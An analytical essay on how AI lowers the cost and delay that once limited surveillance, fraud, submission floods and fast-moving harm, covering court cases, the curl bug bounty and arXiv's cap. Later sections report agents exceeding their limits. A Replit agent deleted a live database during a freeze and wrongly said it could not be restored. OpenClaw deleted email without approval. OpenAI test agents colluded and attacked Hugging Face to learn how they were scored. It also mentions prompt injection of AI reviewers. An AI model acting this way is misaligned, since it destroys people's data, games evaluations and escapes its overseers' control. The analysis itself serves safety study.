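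Some people object that this approach punishes the police for becoming efficient. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome efficiency and oppose only radical increases in power without new legal limits. Their answer seems fair, since a warrant requirement still lets police use GPS once they have shown a good reason. Police used to need such a reason to justify the high cost of a covert team, and a warrant requirement deliberately restores that limit.

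### Searching the past

The Supreme Court has since gone further than the tenfold rule would, without adopting any figure. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned seven days of records of the phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that police needed a warrant, and repeated Alito's remark that following someone for a long time had been "difficult and costly". Because phone companies keep these records about all their customers, police can look up a suspect's past movements without having decided in advance to watch him.

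In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended this to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had no suspect in a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, so they used a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to find the phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Officers narrowed the list in stages, and Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, reasoned that a short extract is little comfort when police can pick it from a record of everybody's movements.

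In dissent, Alito included a technology's "costliness" among the things the Court has considered in the past, but accused the majority of caring only about whether a new tool lets police locate people easily. He has a point, since the Court's reasons mention cost and effort but its rule applies however cheap or brief the old alternative was. However, costs can't be compared in a case like this. No police force could have followed Chatrie in the past, however much it spent, so there is no earlier cost to divide by ten. The nearest older methods, witnesses and security cameras, covered far less.

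Requiring a warrant only partly replaces the limit that expense used to place on how many people police could target. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Judges had approved a reason for each search, but the reason applied to a place, so one warrant could expose everyone who happened to be nearby. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. Google had meanwhile moved these records onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Police seeking the same information now presumably have to start with a particular phone.

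### The cost of reading

Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of studying the data, which made sense for a single car because its movements fit on a map. With a large collection of messages, reading is most of the work. An agency could collect everything and still read almost none of it, so the shortage of analysts still protected people after collection became cheap.

Language models greatly reduce that cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested them on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Using a model to search all of them for passwords and similar secrets cost $60 to $100. A conventional scanning program cost only $1.50 but found about half as many passwords, and over 30% of those it flagged were wrong, compared with under 5% for the model. A model also found sensitive facts that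 no search for a fixed pattern would reveal, such as an executive's affair with a colleague.

At a rough estimate of thirty seconds per email, a person would need about 4,200 hours to read half a million emails, which would cost $208,000 at an FBI agent's rate of $50 an hour. The model was at least 2,000 times cheaper, at less than a dollar per employee. A good investigator would probably notice things the model missed, but the model would still be far cheaper even if it went through the emails several times.

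When reading records costs less, analysts can also search for people they had no prior reason to suspect. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a legal analysis from July 2026, explains that older tools typically matched names or phone numbers across databases. With a language model, an analyst can start with a description, such as people likely to join a protest, and ask who fits it.

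Searches of this kind produce many false matches. Suppose a database covers a million people, of whom 1,000 will join the protest, and a model classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag 950 people who will join and about 50,000 who won't. Telling them apart again takes human time, and an agency may prefer to put everyone flagged on a watchlist. Just Security adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one.

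The law on machine reading is unsettled. Kerr (2026) proposes that the extent of a search should depend on what information people see, directly or by implication, not on how much data a machine processes. A list of likely protesters would count as a search under this test because each name implies something about the person. But the test would give much less weight to the machine's reading of everyone else's messages, the step that used to be too expensive.

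### Data that the government can buy

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that police had forced a company to hand over. US agencies also buy data from brokers, and according to Just Security they argue that *Carpenter* does not cover purchases. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up. Kerr would leave such purchases outside the Fourth Amendment. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of his recent book, criticises that position.

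In February 2026 these purchases became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, refused to let the department use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. His argument on surveillance concerned the work of reading records that the government can already lawfully buy, which cover Americans' movements, browsing and associations. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

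The department insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its chief technology officer said that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it unlikely that the department wanted Anthropic's technology for that purpose, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). But Scott, in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, cites a New York Times report that the government had specifically asked to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, including their location and browsing. Both accounts can be true, because the department does not regard buying data as mass surveillance. Its promise to obey the law also restrains it less than it might seem, because federal law does not limit what the government can do with commercially available data, according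 to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026).

In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By May, the Pentagon had already reached deals with eight other companies. Some of them, including OpenAI, say their agreements ban mass domestic surveillance, but it remains open what that term covers. A company that refuses a contract, like an official who refuses an order, can prevent little if others are willing to do the work.

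Just Security documents the purchases in detail but gives no example of the department using a language model to profile Americans in bulk. The evidence does establish that the data is for sale, that reading it has become cheap, and that no court has required a warrant to buy or read it.

### Fraud aimed at ordinary people

Criminals used to face a similar limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could spend heavily on one valuable target, such as a bank, or send the same crude message to millions of people, but could almost never spend that much on each of many targets. A convincing letter that mentioned someone's employer and recent holiday took time to research and write. Most people were not worth that time to a criminal, so they mostly received crude fraud, which is easier to recognise.

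A personalised fraudulent email now costs almost nothing to write. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one from a target's public social media posts at $0.002 to $0.004. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that building a system to produce such emails takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,120, and finds that AI becomes more profitable than human experts once the target group reaches around 5,000 people.

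Once paid, that initial cost gives an attacker a reason to target as many people as possible, whereas the old cost of researching each target was a reason to target few. Spread over 5,000 people, it comes to $3.22 per person, and over a million, to less than two cents. AI agents that write software should reduce the 260 hours, which would make smaller groups worth attacking.

As with false refund claims, mistakes hardly matter to the sender. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses only about 10% of the proceeds. But cheap text does little to help a fraudster move the money without leaving a trail. The 2024 profit estimates come with a warning that large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

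### Who could always pay

Carlini and colleagues leave governments out of their argument because states that attempt sophisticated attacks already have the resources they need. States often had the resources for surveillance too. During the Vietnam War, the US Army monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. Just Security reports that the programme had some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the pay Bankston and Soltani assume, 1,500 agents would cost about $196 million a year, or roughly $2,000 for each file.

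Expense did limit the army to 100,000 people, about one American in 2,000, and the army chose them largely for their politics. At the time, a small police department with good evidence against a murder suspect might have been unable to pay for a covert team to follow him for four weeks. With a warrant, it can now track a suspect's car for that long for $240.

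## Effort as a limit on what reaches reviewers

The effort needed to follow or deceive each person protected potential targets. Effort also protected recruiters, editors, court clerks and volunteer programmers, who have to read whatever other people send them. Someone who spends a day on a submission probably thinks it has a good chance, so the effort signals that the sender is serious. Effort also limits the number of submissions, good or bad, so that reviewers have time to read them all.

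Review capacity is the number of submissions that reviewers can judge properly in a given time. Suppose reviewers can judge 100 submissions a day and 80 arrive, 20 of them good. They read everything and find all 20. Then writing a submission becomes easy, and 800 arrive, 24 of them good. If the reviewers pick 100 at random, they will find about 3 good ones.

Losing the signal and receiving too many submissions cause different kinds of damage. If 80 submissions still arrive but only 4 are good, the reviewers find all 4, but they read 20 submissions for each good one. If 800 arrive and a quarter are good, as before, a random 100 will contain about 25 good ones. The reviewers then find more good submissions than before, but about 175 others go unread. Better sorting would still leave most of those unread, because 200 submissions are good and the reviewers can judge only 100 a day.

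Effort works as a signal because people with a weak submission have less to gain from sending it. Suppose acceptance is worth $100, and a submission that gets read has a 50% chance of acceptance if the sender is serious and a 5% chance if the sender is careless. Their expected gains are $50 and $5, so if a submission takes between $5 and $50 worth of work, serious people will send one and careless people won't. If an agent can write a submission for 60 cents, careless people will keep sending them until only about 12% get read, which is around 830 submissions a day if reviewers can read 100. By then a serious sender's expected gain has dropped from $50 to $6, so anyone who still has to put in $10 worth of work to write something good will give up.

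### Cover letters

The best evidence on the signal comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which studies Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. It covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, roughly in the middle of that period, and the website added its own proposal-writing tool in April 2023.

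A language model graded each proposal on nine criteria to measure how well it fit the job. Five criteria tested whether the applicant had read and understood the particular job, and the other four covered general matters such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was nearly a copy of another by the same person. Click records showed that before ChatGPT, applicants took about a minute and a half on average between opening a job post and applying, and that the same worker scored higher when she took longer.

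Even this small effort helped applicants. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, but by 2024 that figure had fallen to $15. The score had also predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but by 2024 it no longer did. Proposals written with the website's own tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, up from 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent longer on with the tool tended to score lower.

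The time a worker spent applying still predicted, almost as well as before, whether they would finish the job with a five-star rating. Serious workers were still applying, but employers could no longer identify them by reading their applications. The website could show employers how long each applicant had taken, but applicants would soon learn to inflate that time by leaving the page open.

The average number of applications per job also grew, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Judging by their clicks, employers seriously considered about 12 of them before and 17 afterwards, so they read more applications but a smaller share of the total.

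Galdin and Silbert could not directly observe whether employers were hiring worse workers, so they modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals gave employers no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have slightly higher costs, so they lost jobs to cheaper rivals once they could not show why they were worth more. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before because they paid less for less able workers, so most of the loss fell on good applicants.

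The real market has probably suffered less than the simulated one, since employers in 2024 still put some value on a well-tailored proposal. The job completion rate was also only about 1% lower after ChatGPT's release. This may mean losing the signal did little harm, or that AI helped weaker programmers finish work they would otherwise have abandoned.

Galdin and Silbert also acknowledge contrary evidence from Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who found that improving jobseekers' résumés with software led to more hires. The two results may be compatible. Employers on Freelancer.com showed no clear preference for polished English, but they valued signs that the applicant had read the job post. A tool that writes the whole proposal fakes interest in the job, while one that corrects grammar only removes an obstacle for the applicant.

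### The curl bug bounty

For the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program mentioned earlier, security reports became a much weaker sign of real flaws and then recovered much of their value, which makes it easier to see the effect of volume alone. In April 2019 the maintainers began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs these "bug bounties". By the end they had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení* (2026), a Czech news report. Until about 2024, more than 15% of reports were correct. In 2025 fewer than 5% were, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were plainly wrong AI output. In an earlier case he described, a report gave a careful account of a memory error, with steps to reproduce it, but nothing it described happened in the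 code.

The payments average roughly $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so a report with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being confirmed is worth about $11.50 to its sender. That is too little to justify an afternoon's work, but easily enough to justify a few minutes with a chatbot.

The Linux news site LWN reports that Stenberg tried several other remedies before he gave up on the bounty. He added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked somewhat better, but not well enough. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) described this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project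 blamed the bounty for giving people too strong an incentive to find problems or make them up.

In the earlier notation, the maintainers could not raise *c*, so they lowered *b*. This worked at first, and Root.cz reports a marked drop in submissions. HackerOne's figures also suggest that money mattered. In the bounty's last year, reports to curl rose steeply while those to comparable projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails stayed level or fell slightly, even though AI was just as easy to use against any of them. Stenberg attributes the difference to curl being better known and paying more.

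Curl then began receiving many reports again, and this time most of them were correct. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), published in October, that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and AI had played some part in every one. According to the 24 October issue of his newsletter *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026), about ten arrived each day for several days that month.

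According to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), assessing a report takes hours to days. Better reports take longer, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. The slides also quote a security vendor, Contrast Security, on an AI scan of a large program that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. The vendor calculated that checking every finding for half an hour would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check. Few teams would check them all, but even a quick look costs far more than 9 cents.

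The curl project has since tried to add reviewers. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that since 26 October the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He concedes that each report takes as much work as before, and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw they can read about. He accepts that risk because all the main maintainers were close to the limit of their capacity. The project also restored some friction by limiting each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

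Other bounty programs have run into the same shortage. In March 2026 HackerOne stopped taking new reports for the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software. About 80% of that money went to people who found flaws and 20% went to support repairs. HackerOne said the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them had shifted.

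### Two papers a month

Scientists post papers on the website arXiv before journals have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Kat Boboris of arXiv describes an implicit safeguard that existed before AI. There was "an easily discernible, practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well above it. Nobody now knows where that limit is. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

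The last figure is about 1,345 papers a day. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteers at 150 to 300, or four to nine papers each per day, weekends included. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so good papers could wait for days or weeks. Gault (2026), who reported his remarks for the news site 404 Media, writes that arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and threatened one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI text.

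On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and called this a stopgap. According to the Russian news outlet The Insider (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at those too. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it.

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, so the cap did not bring the total down in its first month. It is much harder to tell whether the cap slowed growth. Submissions rose 4.4% from September, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only 1%. Both months had 22 weekdays, however, so the larger figure is the better measure if scientists mostly upload papers on weekdays. Submissions from January to September were 30% higher than a year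 earlier, equivalent to growth of about 2% a month. October's rise could be slightly below or above that trend.

The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap achieved its purpose. Suppose 200 people had each been sending six weak papers a month. Holding them to two would remove 800 papers, about 2% of September's total. Ordinary growth could easily hide that drop, but moderators might still save a good deal of time if those papers had been the most troublesome. Better measures would be how many papers moderators rejected, how many people uploaded papers, and how long ordinary authors had to wait. September's total at least does not seem to be distorted by authors rushing to submit before the cap, because arXiv announced it on the day it took effect.

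Co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns uploading, because a paper counts only against its uploader. Five people who write together can still submit ten papers a month. Some of this is legitimate, since large laboratories do write many papers, and arXiv would need to know who uploaded what to judge how much is evasion.

The cap of two papers per author replaces the limit on volume better than it replaces the signal that an author thinks a paper is worth reviewing. An author with six papers ready will probably submit the best two, so her choice is some evidence of their quality. But someone whose only paper was written overnight by an AI system gives up nothing by submitting it. The cap will do little if AI mainly increases the number of people who submit, rather than the number of papers per person.

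### Reviewers with AI of their own

Reviewers can use AI too, and a first calculation is encouraging. If a model lets through 90% of good submissions and 10% of bad ones, then on the day when 800 arrive and 24 are good, it will pass about 22 good ones and 78 bad ones. That total of 100 is as many as the reviewers can handle. They now find 22 good submissions, two more than they did when only 80 arrived.

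But people who send bad submissions can learn to get them past the model. If half of the bad ones get through, about 410 submissions will reach the reviewers, and a random 100 of those will contain only 5 good ones. More volume has a similar effect even if the senders don't adapt. With 8,000 submissions, of which 30 are good, the same filter lets through more than 800, and the reviewers will again find about 3 good ones.

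Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, examined 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scientific publishing and found that such adaptation has begun. Researchers have discovered manuscripts with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. In controlled experiments, repeatedly revising a paper in response to an AI reviewer's comments could also raise its score without improving its evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers tested on a fixed set of papers can look more reliable than they will be once authors can study them and respond.

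They conclude that safeguards largely move the burden of detection around. Someone has to check the papers a detector flags, authors have to comply with disclosure rules, and reviewers may leak confidential manuscripts by pasting them into outside systems. Detection errors also burden honest authors. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 honest papers a month, 200 sets of authors would have to show that they had done their own work. Those who write in a second language might find that hardest, and they may also have the most legitimate reason to use AI for their prose.

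Wang and colleagues caution that there is much less direct evidence on how authors adapt to a new policy than on the growth in papers or the policies themselves. In one small example, Curl asked everyone to fill in a declaration form honestly, but soon only people with nothing to hide did so.

Reviewers gain most from AI where a machine can check the claim. Many reports to curl now include a reproducer, a short program that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". A maintainer can run it to see whether the fault is real, so reporters no longer have to show through effort that they are serious. But a reproducer doesn't show whether the fault is dangerous. Stenberg thinks AI is still bad at judging that, as are human reporters.

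Curl has also requested AI-generated reports. In October it joined a service in which Anthropic scans open-source programs for flaws, and on 5 November it received one email claiming 45 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic rated 44 of them low in severity, and many came with a suggested fix. Stenberg reasoned that people with similar tools would otherwise have found the same flaws and reported them one by one. A sorted batch from a known sender should spare the maintainers some duplicates, though they still had to judge all 45 claims.

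A reviewer can't check a cover letter by running a reproducer, and few scientific papers have one for their main claim. An employer can test ability directly with a short paid task, but paying 63 applicants to do one would cost more than most jobs on Freelancer.com pay.

### Submissions that deserved to be made

Some of the new submissions should have been possible all along. The flaws in curl existed before anyone reported them, and Stenberg refuses to ignore accurate reports just because AI found the flaws, since that would leave curl's users exposed.

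Effort can also keep valid legal claims out of court. A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a $300 deposit may not file a claim because finding the right form, gathering the evidence and writing it up would take two days, and the landlord can count on that. If an agent prepares the claim in ten minutes, the court gets another case, which the tenant ought to win.

Suppose 80 tenants a month used to sue and 60 of them had a good case. With help from AI agents, 500 now sue and 300 have a good case. The court's workload has grown sixfold and the share of good claims has fallen from 75% to 60%, so its staff could reasonably feel overwhelmed by poor claims. Yet 240 more people a month are asking for something they are owed. If the court made its forms harder again, tenants with small claims and little spare time would probably give up first, whether or not they were in the right.

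An overloaded institution can find out what it needs with fairly little effort by judging a random sample of its submissions. If 3 in 100 are good, it needs a better way to sort them. If 60 are good, sorting will not be enough, and it needs more reviewers or a quicker way to decide.

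## Delay as time to reconsider and to stop

Friction also causes delay. People who have to wait before acting may change their minds, and when the act itself is slow, others have time to notice and step in. A visitor to the paper archive might lose interest on the way there, and if she went anyway, a clerk might start asking questions on her second day. An agent that reads the same files in ten minutes leaves no time for either.

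### A few days' wait for a handgun

Some US states make people wait several days between buying a gun and taking it home. This safeguard is deliberate, but it is useful evidence about delay in general because most buyers still get the gun. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, lawmakers hope the wait will prevent impulsive suicides and assaults. It also gives the police time to check whether someone is buying a gun for a person barred from owning one. In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia had a waiting period for all guns, and four more states had one for certain types.

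*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examined changes to state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. It compared gun deaths before and after each change with deaths over the same years in states that did not change their law. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. They reduced gun suicides by 7 to 11%, depending on which other factors the study controlled for. That means 22 to 35 fewer gun suicides a year in the average state, according to a passage quoted in *Achieving health equity in US suicides*.

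States choose when to pass waiting-period laws, and a state that passes one may be changing in other ways that reduce violence. Luca and colleagues therefore also examined the Brady Act, a federal law that in 1994 imposed a temporary waiting period on states that had none, so those states did not choose the timing. They again found evidence of fewer gun homicides. But the act also introduced background checks in many of the same states, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the waiting period.

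A 2024 analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, is much less favourable to waiting periods. It estimated how six kinds of gun law affect death rates from the fifth year after a law takes effect. For waiting periods, it estimated 2% fewer gun suicides and 1% fewer gun homicides, both very uncertain. The 95% interval for homicides ran from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the 17% fall that Luca and colleagues found. The interval for suicides ran from a 9% fall to a 6% rise, which includes the lower end of Luca and colleagues' estimate.

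The same analysis estimated a 5% fall in all gun deaths. Nearly all gun deaths are suicides or homicides, so the total can't have fallen by 5% if those fell by only 2% and 1%. The mismatch shows how noisy these estimates are. A modest effect on suicide still seems likely. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, a statistical paper that uses waiting periods as an example, cites a review that found "moderate evidence" for it. The evidence on homicide is weaker.

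A small effect on total gun suicides may hide a large effect on the people whom the law delays. A waiting period does nothing to someone who already has a gun at home. Suppose one gun suicide in ten involves a gun bought within the previous few days. If the law prevented half of those deaths, the total would fall by only 5%.

### Do people find another way?

One objection to relying on delay is that determined people will find another way, so the harm moves elsewhere and the total stays the same. This is roughly what happened when British thieves turned from new cars to older ones. Research on suicide prevention offers the best test. Several countries have restricted access to a common means of suicide nationwide, and because they also record suicides by other means, researchers can see whether the total falls.

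*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains the reasoning behind these restrictions. A suicidal crisis is usually short, and many people in one have a particular means in mind. If they can't get it, the crisis may pass before they turn to another. Some will use another means, but more of them will survive if the restricted one was among the deadliest. The paper goes too far in adding that a crisis will not recur once someone has come through it. Some people do try again, though the argument requires only that many don't.

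*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that suicides fell at these locations after the authorities took preventive measures there, and found no evidence of a change at other places. Some individual studies showed a rise elsewhere, although several found no significant change once they adjusted for population or existing trends. The meta-analysis could not make that adjustment for all of them.

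An earlier review by Pirkis and colleagues did find displacement. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a summary of several reviews, reports that they found 86% fewer deaths a year at the protected places and 44% more at places nearby. The percentages have different starting points, so we can't subtract one from the other. The rise would cancel the fall only if the nearby places had begun with about twice as many deaths as the protected ones. The summary treats the fall as making up for the rise but recommends that the authorities keep watching nearby places.

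National restrictions affect far more people. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* used police and hospital data to study what happened after the country restricted one common means. Deaths by that means fell much more than deaths by another means rose, and the overall suicide rate dropped markedly. The paper notes that there was also some substitution in England and Wales after a similar change, mostly among women and younger men.

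Some people do find another method of suicide, but far too few to cancel the benefit. This is strong evidence against the claim that obstacles only move harm elsewhere. If that claim fails for suicide, nobody should assume that it holds for less grave acts.

### Impulses and plans

Planned wrongdoing is different, mainly because the wish to do it lasts longer. Suppose that half of the people who want to do something have lost the desire after a time *h*. After a wait of *d*, the share who still want to do it is

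2^(−*d*/*h*).

If *h* is one day, 12.5% of people still intend to act after a three-day wait. If *h* is a week, 74% do. For professional fraudsters, whose intent might have an *h* of a year or more, the figure is over 99%.

Professionals can also plan around a wait. A fraudster who has to wait three days before using a new account can open a hundred accounts on Monday and use them all on Thursday. The wait delays the first fraud but does not much reduce the number of frauds. Someone who wants money also seldom cares which shop it comes from, whereas many people in a suicidal crisis do not readily switch to another means.

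The findings on suicide therefore apply fairly well to harm that people do in anger or on a whim, such as the thefts by German motorcycle thieves, many of whom only wanted to get home. They have little bearing on harm that people do for a living, such as a fraud that a gang has planned for months.

AI agents can finish a job while the impulse behind it is still strong. Imagine an employee who is furious with a colleague and wants to publish whatever court records exist on him. Reading the paper files would have taken her several days, and she might have calmed down by the second. An agent may post the results within minutes. We can only guess how often the old delay prevented such things, because nobody designated it as a waiting period and people who calmed down on the way to an archive left no record.

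### Damage during the act

Once a harmful act has begun, the question is how much damage it does before someone stops it. Response time is the time from the start of the act until someone has noticed and stopped it. If the act does damage at a steady rate, then

damage = rate × response time.

If someone stops a mistaken deletion after 12 minutes, a person deleting 10 records a minute will have destroyed 120, and an agent deleting 10,000 a minute will have destroyed 120,000. To limit the agent to 120 records, someone would have to stop it within 0.72 seconds, which is too short for a person to read a warning, let alone decide what to do.

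A fast act may also attract attention sooner, but it can do more damage while someone responds. Suppose an alarm sounds after 50 deletions, whatever their speed, and the person on duty then needs five minutes to understand the alarm and stop the deletions. In those five minutes, another 50 records are lost at 10 deletions a minute, and another 50,000 at 10,000 a minute. Better detection alone can't solve the problem if a person still has to respond.

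The formula has an upper limit, because nobody can destroy more records than exist. It also assumes that every record is equally valuable and every loss is permanent. Four incidents show how much these assumptions matter.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The fault was in an ordinary program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

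A technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the first orders of the day set it running again. The old code could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and cost Knight about $170,000 a second. A clerk placing an order every ten seconds would have placed 270 in that time.

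From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw at once that large positions were building up, so they spent most of the response time looking for the cause. The account that held the unwanted shares also held positions from other sources, and the monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This started the old code on those servers too and made the losses worse.

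Knight stayed connected to the market throughout. If someone had cut the connection after five minutes, the loss would have been about $51 million at the average rate. The SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system and no way for the program to halt when it malfunctioned. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion, so if they grew evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second.

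The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the original mistake, which had nothing to do with speed. But the mistake became so large because the trading was fast. In the SEC's words, fast automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight could undo the trades only by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold, which cost it $460 million.

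### Two agents with permission to delete

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a program with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database. It held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to make any more changes without his explicit permission.

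The agent could delete the roughly 2,400 records because it had permission to change live data at a time when it had no need to. Nothing enforced Lemkin's freeze, so like the German helmet rule before 1980, it did not make the prohibited act harder. The agent's speed did not make the deletion possible, since a person with access to a database can also erase it with one short command. But speed did affect the chance of stopping it. At 10,000 records a minute, the deletion would have taken about 14 seconds, while at 10 a minute it would have taken four hours, and Lemkin might have noticed in time.

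The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent without access to the live data can't delete it, however fast it acts. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent only plans.

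A smaller incident shows how response time can depend on where the off switch is. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how she had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting messages without waiting. She noticed quickly and used her phone to tell it to stop, but that didn't work, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. She later explained that her inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of their conversation and lost her original instruction.

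Yue noticed the problem and decided what to do almost immediately. The delay came from having no working way to stop the agent from where she was. As in the Replit case, the agent had a power its task didn't require, since it could have drawn up a list without being able to delete anything. Most email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so people can usually recover them if they notice the loss soon enough.

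### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many more agents and a much slower response. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Many received tasks that turned out to be impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents did next. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Some of these acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on.

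Readers can work out the response time from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an earlier run of the same test. They let it continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have compromised a shared internal service and take it offline. |
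| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face production machine. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command of their own on such a machine. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems. |
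| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin to stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in. |

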